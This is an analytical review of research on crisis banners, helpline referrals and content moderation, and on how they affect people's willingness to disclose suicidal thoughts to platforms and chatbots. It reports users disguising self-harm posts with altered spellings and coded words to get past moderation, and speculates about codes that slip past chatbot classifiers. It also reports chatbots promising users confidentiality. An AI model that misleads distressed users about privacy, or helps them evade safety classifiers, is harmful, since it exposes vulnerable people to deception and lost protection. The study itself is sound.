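Many people are willing to label a post as sensitive and publish it anyway. Paradise Vit and Puzis (2025), in *The use of trigger warnings on social media*, collected 48,168 posts on X, formerly Twitter, whose writers had added a trigger-warning hashtag. Mental health was among the most common subjects, and people used such hashtags more often over the years. Labelling is still far from a general habit, since most of the nearly five million posts they collected on subjects such as suicide and abuse had no warning. These writers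 also chose the label themselves, as a courtesy to readers, whereas a platform that adds one is judging the writer and can be wrong.

In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 59% of people whose posts a platform had censored or removed for self-harm content called the experience harmful or extremely harmful. The figure was 87% when the post was about recovery, raising awareness or positive mental health, and 90% when the platform had acted because healed scars were visible. People seem to mind more when a platform treats their recovery or their body as a danger to others.

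Those figures rely on people's memories, and people who felt badly treated may have been more willing to answer a long survey on the subject. The three groups also overlap and may differ in other ways. Even so, the pattern matters for risk flags, because companies that prefer false alarms to missed cases accept more of the mistakes that people in this survey resented most. A banner is much milder than deleting someone's post, so people would probably resent it less.

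People responded better to a gentler measure, a message that some platforms send to a person whose post another user has reported out of concern. This is probably the closest thing on social media to a chatbot's crisis banner, since both appear because of something the person wrote. Of the respondents, 66.3% thought such a message was helpful, and 28.0% said it would make them more likely to seek help. But 50.6% thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely, which means many must have thought it both helpful and potentially isolating. Only a fifth had ever seen one of these messages, so most of the answers are guesses. Several people interviewed for the study said they would rather hear from a friend.

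### Altered spellings and coded words

People who dislike how a platform treats their words can stop posting or change their wording so that the platform doesn't recognise it. The best-known case involves Instagram communities that encouraged eating disorders. After bad publicity in 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several of the tags they used and attached advisories to others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags, some with just an extra letter at the end.

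The users kept posting, but anyone who counted posts under the original tags would have thought they had stopped. In the terms used for chatbots, they were disguising what they wrote, so the software could no longer easily match it to the list of restricted words.

The cause of the spelling changes is much less clear. Instagram's search block gave users a practical reason to change a tag's spelling, because nobody could find posts through a blocked tag. Posts could still be found through a tag that carried only an advisory, so users who changed its spelling would more plausibly be reacting to the label. Comparing the two kinds of tag could therefore help separate the causes, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Instagram presumably blocked the tags it considered most dangerous, and the people who used those may have been more determined to continue. Users could also see that both measures were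 part of the same crackdown, and might have changed a tag with only an advisory because they expected a block next.

Later behaviour is harder to explain by search alone. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an essay in the online media journal *Flow*, reports that some users stopped using tags or any other wording that would connect their posts to these communities. Users who drop tags lose much of the audience they could keep by altering them, so they are unlikely to do it just because a search was blocked. They may have feared that the platform would remove their posts or close their accounts, or they may not have wanted anyone to classify them. Platforms did remove such content, so fear of removal is the simpler explanation.

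Similar codes exist for suicide. One person interviewed by Marchant and colleagues said that people write "sewerslide" to get a post past review, and that anyone can then see it. This person blamed "extreme limits" on what users may post, which again suggests that people use codes to avoid removal rather than labels. This is one person's account, and none of the 17 people interviewed had had a post of their own removed.

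In the survey, about one in ten respondents said that the restrictions platforms introduced in 2019 had changed what they posted. These restrictions included blurring, removal, warnings and messages about help, and respondents weren't asked which of them had made the difference or what they had changed. Some may have stopped posting graphic images, as the platforms intended.

The one-in-ten figure probably understates how many people the rules affected. Six in ten respondents were 16 or 17 when they answered in 2022, so they were about 13 or 14 in 2019. Many would have had little experience of posting under the old rules, and someone who has always used coded language would not report a change. Others may never have posted about self-harm. But nearly everyone in the survey had self-harmed, and a sample of ordinary users would include far fewer people with anything to disguise.

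None of this evidence shows that a label alone makes people disguise what they write. Blocking and removal give them a much stronger reason to do so, because they stop a post from reaching anyone. For chatbots, the evidence is therefore more relevant to refusals than to banners. A refusal deprives a user of a response, much as removal deprives an Instagram user of an audience, so she may well rephrase her message to continue the conversation. A banner above a sympathetic reply gives her less reason to rephrase, because she still gets the response she wanted.

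### How far the comparison with a risk flag holds

The most reassuring finding about trigger warnings is that they don't reliably cause avoidance. This is weaker evidence about risk flags, because a trigger warning describes someone else's material, while a risk flag shows a speaker how a system has judged her own words. Readers say they look because they are curious, and the warning may add to their curiosity. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot that she wants to die already knows what she would say. She may be curious about the chatbot's answer, but a canned referral satisfies that quickly. If curiosity offsets some avoidance among readers, speakers could avoid the subject more because they are less curious.

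A speaker also has more to lose by going ahead than a reader does. A reader who ignores a trigger warning risks a few minutes of distress, and usually nobody else finds out. Someone who ignores a risk flag may worry about a reviewer, a parent or the police, even if the banner offers only a phone number. The soldiers who hid suicidal thoughts on official forms knew what the questions were about but feared what would happen to their answers, a risk that no trigger-warning experiment has included.

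The first flag appears after the person has disclosed, so it can't deter what she has already written. But it can act as a trigger warning for what she writes next, or for the next conversation in which the subject comes up. To test whether flags produce the same anticipatory anxiety as trigger warnings, researchers would have to measure her anxiety after the flag appears and before her next message.

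There are reasons to expect a banner to increase distress. The warning screens made people anxious even when they never saw the images underneath, and the warning before a personal memory also made people feel worse. But a person who has just written about suicide may already be so distressed that a banner adds little. According to Bridgland and colleagues, one reason trigger warnings fail is that they tend to describe how people may react without explaining how to feel better. A banner with a helpline number at least offers something to do, so it might even calm the person.

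Even if a banner makes people anxious, they won't necessarily say less. In the trigger-warning experiments, people became more anxious but mostly looked at the material anyway. The same could happen in a chat, particularly if the person badly wants to talk. Anxiety seems more likely to silence someone who was already unsure about speaking, and these experiments rarely included anyone in that position. A researcher who found that a banner raised anxiety would therefore still have to check what people then wrote.

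Disguise could also work differently with a chatbot. On social media, a coded word gets past the software and reaches people who understand it. In a chat, a code is useful only if the chatbot can interpret it and the separate classifier misses it. Such codes may exist, since the classifier is often a smaller model, but a user could find them only by trial and error. That would be hard if the warning banner appeared as erratically as the one in ChatGPT Health. Instagram users could see at once whether a tag still worked, and could copy new ones from each other. A chatbot user on her own would find it easier to hide the problem, for example by saying that she was only tired.

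## Do people use the helplines they are shown?

Most people who see a helpline number don't expect to use it. In a trial on the peer-support app Koko, only about a fifth of people whose posts suggested a crisis said they were very likely to use the services on their screen. Someone can ignore a helpline and still carry on describing how she feels, but most of this research records only whether people sought help, not whether they kept talking about their feelings.

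### Why people in danger turn help down

Help negation is the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts to be less willing to seek help. Clinicians noticed it among patients who left treatment. *Help Negation After Acute Suicidal Crisis* (Rudd, Joiner and Rajab, 1995) compared suicidal patients who completed treatment with those who withdrew once the immediate crisis had passed, and found that those who withdrew were a high-risk group. *Suicidal ideation and help-negation* (Deane, Wilson and Ciarrochi, 2001) found the same tendency among university students, most of whom were not close to a crisis.

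Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian students. Those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to seek help from nobody. Depression made the pattern stronger for friends and family.

More recent studies suggest that the effect is real but small. In *Unraveling the threads of trauma*, a study of Black young adults, suicidal thoughts had a correlation of −0.13 with favourable attitudes to seeking help, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in those attitudes. *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men*, from an Irish university, adjusted for stigma, depression and other factors, and found that men who scored ten points higher on suicide risk scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on attitudes to seeking help. Many people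 with severe suicidal thoughts are therefore quite willing to accept help, and a company shouldn't assume that referring them is pointless.

These surveys also can't show which came first. Suicidal thoughts may make people withdraw, but people who keep their problems to themselves may also be more likely to become suicidal. *Exploring the Association Between Help-Seeking Intentions and Suicidal Ideation* gives some support to the second possibility. Among 7,828 Australian men, those more inclined to turn to friends or family had lower odds of newly developing suicidal thoughts, while willingness to see a professional made no clear difference. That study was also cross-sectional, so it can't establish the order either.

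Researchers disagree about why people turn help down. They have tested hopelessness, bad experiences of help, stigma, shame and worries about confidentiality, but none fully explains it, according to *Social comparison of mental health deliberate self injury and help negation* (2023). Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi studied 269 high school students and found that beliefs and attitudes about professional help could account for the reluctance to see professionals (*Can Hopelessness and Adolescents' Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help Account for Help Negation?*). In another study, Wilson, Svenson and Caputi compared 279 people who had suicidal thoughts with 279 who didn't, none of whom were seeking help (*Cognitive, affective and social processes involved in help-negation after critical suicidal thoughts*, 2013). They concluded that distorted thinking was not the main reason people turn help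 down, and pointed instead to how people manage their emotions and how much support they feel they have.

Why people refuse a helpline affects what a chatbot should say. Two sentences of fact might change the minds of people who wrongly believe the helpline will send the police, but will do little for those who refuse because they are exhausted or feel that nobody cares. Wilson, Svenson and Caputi warned that suicide prevention campaigns could do harm by implying that mistaken beliefs are the main problem.

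Lack of information seems to be a minor obstacle to seeking help. In interviews reported in *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people*, people who had attempted suicide while living with depression and alcohol misuse were largely aware of the help available but reluctant to use it, partly because friends and relatives had judged them before. According to MDedge's *Young Adults With Suicidal Ideation*, young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts who had never texted a crisis line cited embarrassment and doubts about whether it would work. Those who had texted one were more likely to already have a mental health provider. A canned referral doesn't address people's embarrassment, their doubts about whether the helpline works, or their past experience of being judged.

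### Helpline notices on search engines

In 2010, long before people confided in chatbots, search engines began showing a notice with a helpline's contact details when someone searched for information about suicide. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined ten months of searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the US and UK, so the researchers could compare people in Hong Kong and Taiwan who saw a notice with people there who didn't.

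In Taiwan, 80.1% of Bing users, who saw no notice, later made another suicide-related search, compared with 75.5% of Google users, who did see one. In Hong Kong, the figures were 69.6% for Bing users and 75.0% for Google users. Chance could easily explain both differences. Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that the notices were not associated with harm and that any benefit was small.

Someone who felt watched when the notice appeared might stop searching for anything about suicide. The research wasn't looking for this effect, and its results show no clear sign of it, but the samples were too small to rule it out. The Hong Kong percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of just 23 Bing users and 28 Google users. For Taiwan, a rough calculation puts the notice's true effect between a 13-percentage-point drop and a 4-point rise in the share of people who searched again. Participants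 had also agreed to let a browser toolbar log their searches, so they may have minded being watched less than most people would.

A second analysis used about 20 million observations from Bing and found no significant link between the notice and what people clicked. Despite its size, it is almost worthless on this point. Bing's notices depended on the region, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the notice from that of living in Hong Kong or Taiwan. The estimate for the notice was 9.3, with a standard error of 34.

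The researchers also compared people who clicked on the notice with people who didn't, and found that later suicide searches were about equally common in the two groups, at 38.6% and 40.1% (p = 0.42). The paper's abstract reports this p-value for displaying the notice, but the body reports it for clicking. The published test statistics imply that fewer than 2% of the 49,950 people in this comparison clicked. But people could have phoned the number without clicking, and the logs don't record calls, so the rate of helpline use is unknown.

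Ordinary search results may have mattered more than the box. People whose results contained a larger share of suicide prevention pages were more likely to search for prevention information in the following week, with a hazard ratio of 1.18. No other factor in the model predicted such searches. But people's search terms helped determine which pages they saw, so those who saw more prevention pages may already have been more ready to seek help.

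### A trial that asked people why not

Researchers have to ask people afterwards to learn how many used a referral. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*. They studied Koko, an anonymous app where people posted short descriptions of stressful situations and other users replied. In a separate survey, Koko's users were 18 on average, and about two-thirds were female.

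The researchers tested a barrier reduction intervention, a short message that asks people why they would not use a service and responds to their reason. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app as soon as they joined. Software then read their posts and flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, with human moderators checking the uncertain cases. Of these, 775 had the version with the intervention and 805 had the ordinary one.

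The app's chatbot immediately asked every flagged user what was troubling them most. Those who reported a serious concern, such as suicidal thoughts, answered a few more questions. The chatbot then showed everyone a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Users of the ordinary version then went back to the app. In the other version, the chatbot went on to ask, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

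Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and they went back to the app too. The rest saw a list of common reasons for avoiding crisis services and could select any that applied. People most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and not wanting the police called (42.5%). Each reason led to a brief reply. For example, people worried about the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

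Several hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9% of the intervention group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Those figures leave out the 58.7% of flagged users who never replied. If none of them had used a service, the rates would be 20.51% and 16.14%. The paper gives the ratio between these as 1.20, which must be an error, since the percentages give 1.27. On that assumption, the intervention led about one extra person in 23 to try a service, though the true gain could plausibly be anything from half a percentage point to eight points.

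The improvement is worthwhile for something that takes so little effort to add, but it is based on what people reported to an app that had just urged them to get help. Those who had gone through the menu had more reason to say they had followed the advice. Morris also co-founded Koko, and no independent team has yet repeated the result there.

It is also unclear which part of the intervention worked. The control group was never asked how likely they were to use the services, and being asked may itself have prompted some people to act. If the replies prompted people to seek help, those who read more of them should have been more likely to do so. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no such pattern, but their groups were small, so they could have missed one.

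Many people who had said they were not likely to use the services later reported using one (43.3%, compared with 69.0% of those who had said "very likely"). A chatbot user who declines a referral may likewise use it later, so mentioning it once and then continuing the conversation may achieve more than it seems to. Among Koko's users in the intervention group, 18.5% said they had used a crisis text line, but only 5.2% said they had used a suicide hotline. A banner that leads with a phone number may therefore be offering the option that people of this age want least.

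Help negation predicts that the users in most danger would be the least willing to use the list, but the Koko data give this little support. Users' answers to the "how likely" question were unrelated to suicidal thoughts or level of risk. The only hint of help negation was that people who never answered the follow-up were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%). But everyone in this comparison was already distressed enough to be flagged, which leaves less room for severity to make a difference.

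### Why a Dutch helpline got a different result

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, tried a similar idea on its website. About 3,800 people a month take its anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% score as having severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes a trial with 1,222 people who scored above the threshold for severe thoughts and did not say they were very likely to call.

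All of them were asked why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read the website's general advice. Everyone then chose between a button marked "exit" and one that led to the helpline.

The tailored message made no detectable difference to whether people chose the helpline. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose it. But those who had read the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Because the helpline is anonymous, nobody knows whether they did.

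If the two interventions were equally effective, chance would produce results this far apart only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. One possible explanation is that the control groups were treated differently. Koko's control group only saw a list, while the Dutch control group also had to say what was holding them back. If answering that question makes people more likely to act, both Dutch groups benefited and the trial could detect only what the tailored text added. More than a third of the Dutch control group chose the helpline, far above the usual rate of under 10%. However, people who volunteer for a study may be unusually cooperative, and pressing a button when everyone has to make a choice is easier than finding a link.

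The trials also measured different things. Participants in the Dutch trial had to decide within minutes, while Koko's users typically had about 11 hours. 113 recorded what people clicked, but Koko relied on what they said. Both trials found an improvement in what people said, but 113 found no improvement in what they clicked, so the messages may mostly improve people's answers.

The reasons people gave also differed. The table lists them for the reluctant Koko users who answered the follow-up and for the Dutch participants who finished. The percentages aren't comparable between the two groups because Koko users could choose several reasons and Dutch participants only one.

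| Koko users' reasons | % | Dutch participants' reasons | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53.1 | My problems aren't serious enough | 27.1 |
| Don't want police called | 42.5 | The helpline can't help me | 20.6 |
| Thoughts too intense | 30.7 | Scared to talk about my feelings | 18.9 |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7 | Would rather solve it myself | 12.3 |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7 | Scared that people will find out | 11.0 |
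| | | Other reasons | 10.1 |

Koko's menu left out the most common reason in the Netherlands. In earlier research on the app, about 13% of users had said that they weren't really in danger or could handle things themselves. Jaroszewski and colleagues decided not to answer this objection because they couldn't know whether a particular person was wrong, and feared that contradicting her would feel dismissive. A mistaken belief about the police is much easier to correct. The Dutch team tried to answer the harder objections, and a short text may be a weak way to convince someone that her problems are serious enough.

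The tailored message may even have led a few people to leave the study early. Of those assigned to it, 60.5% finished, compared with 65.8% of those assigned to the general advice. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so this is only weak evidence. Assuming that nobody who left early went to the helpline, 20.0% of the tailored-message group went, compared with 23.5% of the general-advice group. Van der Burgt reports that estimating the missing answers statistically did not change the main result.

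As in the Koko trial, severity made little difference. The participants all had severe suicidal thoughts, and those with higher severity scores were about as likely to choose the helpline as those with lower scores. Older people were less likely to choose it.

Giving users a list of fears to choose from could create new fears, a risk that neither trial could measure. Koko's chatbot has to mention the police to find out whether someone is afraid of them, and this might worry a user who had never thought of the police. German voters who received a leaflet about data protection reacted similarly. An open question, such as what makes calling feel difficult, would avoid suggesting a particular fear. Chatbots could easily ask such a question, but they rarely did in the audit by Nepal and colleagues.

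### A one-minute programme and an abandoned trial

A later study, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), reported a much larger effect. Social media platforms had flagged its participants as possibly in crisis and referred them to Koko, by then a non-profit. Half received the usual response, the number of the 988 lifeline, and the other half received a single-session intervention that took about a minute.

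Of those who went through the programme, 78.02% reported using the resources they were given, compared with 38.64% of those who got only the hotline. Ten minutes later, their hopelessness had also fallen by 0.35 standard deviations more than the hotline-only group's, but this estimate is uncertain. The plausible range runs from 0.03, which is almost no difference, to 0.67.

The gap in reported use is too big to be luck, even though the published figures fit only 71 of 91 people in one group and 34 of 88 in the other. But each group was reporting on whatever it had been given. If the programme pointed people to anything easier than calling a hotline, some of the gap comes from the resource rather than how it was presented. People who had just completed a programme may also have counted it as a resource they had used. And people who follow a platform's referral to Koko have already accepted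 one offer of help, so they are hardly typical of those who see a crisis banner.

Even so, the 39% in the hotline group is close to the 40% in Koko's earlier control group. Both are far higher than click rates on search notices would suggest. People who search for information about suicide include students, journalists and bereaved people, while a post that triggers a crisis detector usually describes the writer's own distress. Chatbot users who trigger a banner probably fall between these groups, since the banners also appear for novelists and worried parents.

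A trial on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans, could have addressed the question of risk flags more directly. Harvard University's registry entry, *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)*, describes a plan in which software would flag posts containing worrying language and RallyPoint's response would be randomized. According to the trial directory Syfrah (2023), members in the intervention group would see a pop-up offering crisis services as soon as their post was flagged, and those reluctant to use them would get a menu of barriers like Koko's. Staff would send members of both groups a supportive message, usually within a day.

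Only one group would therefore have seen an automatic flag, a contrast missing from the Koko and Dutch trials. The planned outcome was still whether people reported contacting services within 24 hours. The researchers could also have measured how much each group later posted about their distress, although the effects of the pop-up and the menu would have been hard to separate.

The trial began in November 2023 and ended early, in March 2025, with 29 participants. An earlier listing, Harvard University's *Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans*, gave the expected enrollment as 1,000. The registry shows no results, and 29 participants were too few to give a useful answer. A companion trial, which aimed to get other members to reply to flagged posts, also stopped early, according to Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce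 Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)*. That approach deserves another attempt. In a military survey the researchers cite, about half of service members preferred to talk to a peer or partner when stressed, while 4% to 7% preferred a medical or mental health professional.

### Why low uptake is not deterrence

The most common reason Koko users gave for avoiding crisis services was that they just wanted to chat, so low helpline use doesn't prove that the notice drove people away. A company's figures would show a user who declined for this reason as a failed referral, even if she went on to tell the chatbot everything.

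Someone who won't call a helpline because the police might come has the same reason to hide her thoughts from a chatbot, if she suspects that it might alert someone. More than four in ten of the Koko users who were reluctant to use a helpline feared police involvement. Both groups in the trial saw the list of services, so comparing them can't show how many of these users the list made more guarded.

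One detail of the Koko trial does resemble deterrence. When the chatbot first contacted the 1,580 flagged users, 34.5% denied being in crisis. Of these, 281 said the software had made a mistake, and 264 said they had been writing about someone else. Based on the software's known error rate, Jaroszewski and colleagues expected about 150 people (9.5%) to have been flagged wrongly. That leaves roughly 130 who reported a mistake when the software may have been right. Some of the 264 may also have been writing about themselves.

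Among those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% of the people who had claimed a mistake said they had used a crisis service, as did 47.8% of those who had claimed to be writing about someone else. The rate for all participants was 44%. Jaroszewski and colleagues took these rates as a sign that some of the denials were untrue.

They may be right that the users hid their distress, since anyone who denied a serious problem could skip further questions about suicide. Participants in the phone surveys described by Knorr and Ammerman similarly understated their suicidal thoughts to avoid a call from the researchers. The Koko users had just posted about their distress to strangers, so if they hid it, they did so only after software responded to their posts.

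But there are other possible explanations. A person worried about a friend might contact a crisis line for advice, and someone might have exaggerated in a post and then truthfully taken it back. Others may have answered the follow-up carelessly or said yes to please the chatbot. Such answers would also undermine the trial's main result, which depends on the same question. If four in ten people with no crisis claimed to have used a crisis service, we could learn very little from the 39.8% in the control group about how many people really sought help.

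The denials also came before users saw the list of services, so the helplines can't have caused them. If anything did, it was the message telling users that the software had flagged their post. The denials are therefore more relevant to risk flags than to canned referrals. But every flagged user received the message, and nobody knows how many would have taken back what they wrote if a friend had asked the same question.

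## How do chatbot users react to referrals and safety messages?

Chatbot users have told researchers a lot about how referrals and refusals feel, but their accounts can't show how many people these messages deter from disclosing. A randomised trial could show this, but none seems to exist yet. A few experiments come close, and the rest of the evidence is from surveys and interviews.

### The nearest experiments

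In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and emotions. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the chatbot. One included a promise to collect little personal information and protect it. Another included a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. The third included both messages, and the fourth included neither.

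The warning didn't make students less willing to use the chatbot. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 3.28 with neither message, 3.48 with the warning alone, 3.66 with the privacy promise alone and 4.00 with both. The warning alone also raised their intention to seek professional help when they needed it, from 3.34 to 3.77. A data protection leaflet made German voters suspicious, but the privacy promise had no such apparent effect on the students, perhaps because they already knew that the subject was sensitive.

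However, the questions about use and help-seeking closely followed the warning's own advice. Students rated whether they would use the chatbot as a supplement in appropriate situations and whether they would turn to professionals if their distress became severe. A student could agree with both and still tell the chatbot less, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask about disclosure. The warning was also part of a description addressed to everyone, so it was more like the notice about depression in the clinic bathroom than a banner that appears just after someone mentions suicide.

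In an experiment described in *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, half of the 200 participants spent 220 seconds reading about a counselling service's safety standards, including a system that supposedly detects suicidal thoughts within 0.3 seconds. The material also described human supervision, data security and privacy audits, so we can't tell from the experiment how people felt about the detection system alone. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* cites an experiment in which a chatbot acted as a go-between for users and mental health professionals, but it was about the chatbot's conversational style.

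There is a little more research on privacy rules. According to the review *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, users were more willing to disclose when they knew a chatbot would not keep their information indefinitely or share it across platforms. This is consistent with the experiment in which people felt more comfortable talking about loneliness to a chatbot that said it would forget them.

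### Why people confide in a chatbot

A safety message could deter people by removing whatever attracted them to the chatbot. The most detailed evidence on what attracts them comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Reddit posts by people who had turned to AI in distress, then used the findings to write a survey. They recruited 202 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them reported a recent mental health concern and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year.

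Of these, 51.5% had suicidal thoughts during that year, and 37.1% actively thought about killing themselves. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), which was also the reason people most often called the most important (17.8%). More than half (53.0%) feared being judged or misunderstood. Fewer people said professional help was too expensive (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%). The survey listed more reasons about relationships than about access, which would inflate the combined total for relationships but doesn't explain why so many people chose not wanting to burden others.

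Some participants who wanted to avoid burdening others had people they could have talked to. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so at least a fifth of all participants wanted to avoid burdening others but did not say they lacked someone they trusted.

About one in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to look after him during a hospital stay. Telling someone in this position that helplines rarely call the police would not help much, because they fear what going into hospital would do to the person they care for. A further 27.7% thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help, which was also the most common objection among users of the Dutch helpline's website.

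Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, recruited through the non-profit Mental Health America. When explaining why, 33% said they feared judgement, 32% had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. The burden figure is less than half the one in the larger survey, probably because people tick more reasons on a list than they think to write down.

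The testimonies also show why a friend or relative can be the wrong person to suggest. In 40% of cases, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship. One person was having trouble with the boyfriend who was their only source of support. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+, lived among hostile people, and had not come out to family or friends.

These reasons suggest that different signals would deter different people. A notice that a relative may be told seems likely to trouble someone who doesn't want to worry their family. Someone who fears hospital would probably be more concerned about a human reviewer, and someone who fears judgement might object to the banner itself. Neither study tested these predictions.

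A company's warning that it may share a conversation would also contradict what chatbots have told many users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 47.5% of participants said that a chatbot had promised them confidentiality, and 69.9% of those thought it should. Users who receive such a warning after being promised confidentiality have reason to feel deceived as well as exposed.

### Which reply people prefer after a suicide disclosure

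Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate.

Three of the six replies put outside help first. The chatbot could show standard crisis resources immediately, acknowledge what the person had said before showing the resources, or connect the person to a human at once. The other three put more weight on the conversation. The chatbot could ask a few questions about safety before giving tailored resources, ask what help the person wanted and stay with them while offering options, or carry on and give resources only if the person asked or was clearly in immediate danger.

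Participants preferred the reply that acknowledged the person before showing standard resources. They ranked it above showing the same resources straight away, so a sentence of acknowledgement seems to matter even when the referral is standard. They disagreed most about connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. If everyone had ranked the replies at random, each figure would have been about 17%.

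The researchers then calculated how strongly each participant favoured outside help by subtracting the average rank of the three outside-help replies from the average rank of the three conversational ones. A score of +3 would mean that a participant had ranked all three outside-help replies at the top, and −3 that they had ranked them all at the bottom.

The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers. People without suicidal thoughts gave the outside-help replies an average rank of 2.85 and the conversational ones 4.15. Among those with two or more risk markers, the averages were almost identical, at about 3.47 and 3.54.

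Varadarajan and colleagues point out that people wanted escalation least where clinical guidelines would recommend it most strongly. This is worrying, but a score near zero doesn't mean that people at high risk opposed outside help. They may have had no strong preference, or they may have been evenly split. The score also groups a helpline number with an immediate human connection, so it can't show which of them people at higher risk liked less.

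Help negation would predict this difference between the groups, although the Koko trial found little sign of it. This survey could detect it more easily because it included many people with no suicidal thoughts. Past experience could also explain the difference, since people with several risk markers are more likely to have called a helpline or stayed in a psychiatric hospital, and they may have found that it didn't help.

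The question was about an appropriate reply to somebody else, so how a person ranked a helpline number may not predict whether she would keep talking after seeing one in her own conversation.

### Why people approve of referrals they don't act on

The survey asked participants whether a chatbot should behave in each of the ways they had encountered. The table shows some of the results. The first column of figures is the percentage of all participants who had encountered the behaviour, and the other three are percentages of those who had encountered it and gave an opinion.

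| What the chatbot did | Encountered it | Should | It depends | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise the user's thoughts | 96.5 | 87.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Was warm and suitably validating | 97.5 | 81.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1 | 80.3 | 18.0 | 1.7 |
| Suggested a friend, relative or peer | 85.1 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 2.3 |
| Encouraged the user to keep talking to it | 77.2 | 33.3 | 52.9 | 13.7 |
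| Gave generic or repetitive replies | 81.2 | 8.1 | 27.5 | 64.4 |

Varadarajan and colleagues report inconsistent figures on referrals. In the main text, they write that 97.9% of people who had received a referral endorsed it, and that people endorsed this behaviour most strongly. Their detailed figures put outright approval at 80.3%, lower than for help with organising thoughts and for warmth. Adding the people who answered "it depends" gives 98.3%, so the 97.9% may come from a similar calculation. The detailed figures are the better guide, and they still show that hardly anyone thought a chatbot should never refer people to professional or crisis support.

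Yet people who had received such referrals were about as likely as others to say they had contacted a professional after using AI (odds ratio 1.09, plausible range 0.66 to 1.86). People who had been advised to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to say they had contacted a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, plausible range 1.34 to 3.49). Doubling the odds would raise a 30% chance of doing so to about 46%.

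These findings can be reconciled, because people can think a chatbot should mention a crisis line without wanting to call one themselves. Most participants were already in care, and therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional (odds ratio 2.33). A referral had little to offer someone already seeing a therapist. One Reddit user in the earlier part of the study said a standard crisis message wouldn't affect them much in an acute crisis because they already knew the information.

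Referrals might also work better than the odds ratio indicates. Chatbots presumably give more referrals to users who sound worse, and if those users are less inclined to seek help, a modest benefit could fail to show up in the average. The range of plausible values includes both a substantial benefit and some harm.

Users' existing relationships may partly explain the result for friends and relatives, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned a sister she gets on with. Oddly, contacting a professional was more strongly associated with a suggestion to contact a friend or relative than with a suggestion to contact a professional, possibly because people who are directed to friends or relatives are readier to seek help of any kind.

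If the suggestion does work, it worked on people who often used a chatbot specifically to avoid burdening others. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be for them. A chatbot might correct that mistake more easily than it could remove a well-founded fear of hospital. But it could also send someone to a relative who makes things worse.

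Users approve of referrals, but they dislike the canned wording that some referrals use. Almost two-thirds of those who had received generic or repetitive replies said a chatbot shouldn't give them, and people who received more of them reported more negative outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone. The correlation was 0.37 after adjustment for distress, suicidal thoughts and amount of AI use. But people who felt worse afterwards may have remembered the replies as more generic. The correlation may also have little to do with referrals, because the survey question covered any repetitive reply. One participant, for example, complained that the chatbot forgot what they had told it.

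### When a safety message feels like rejection

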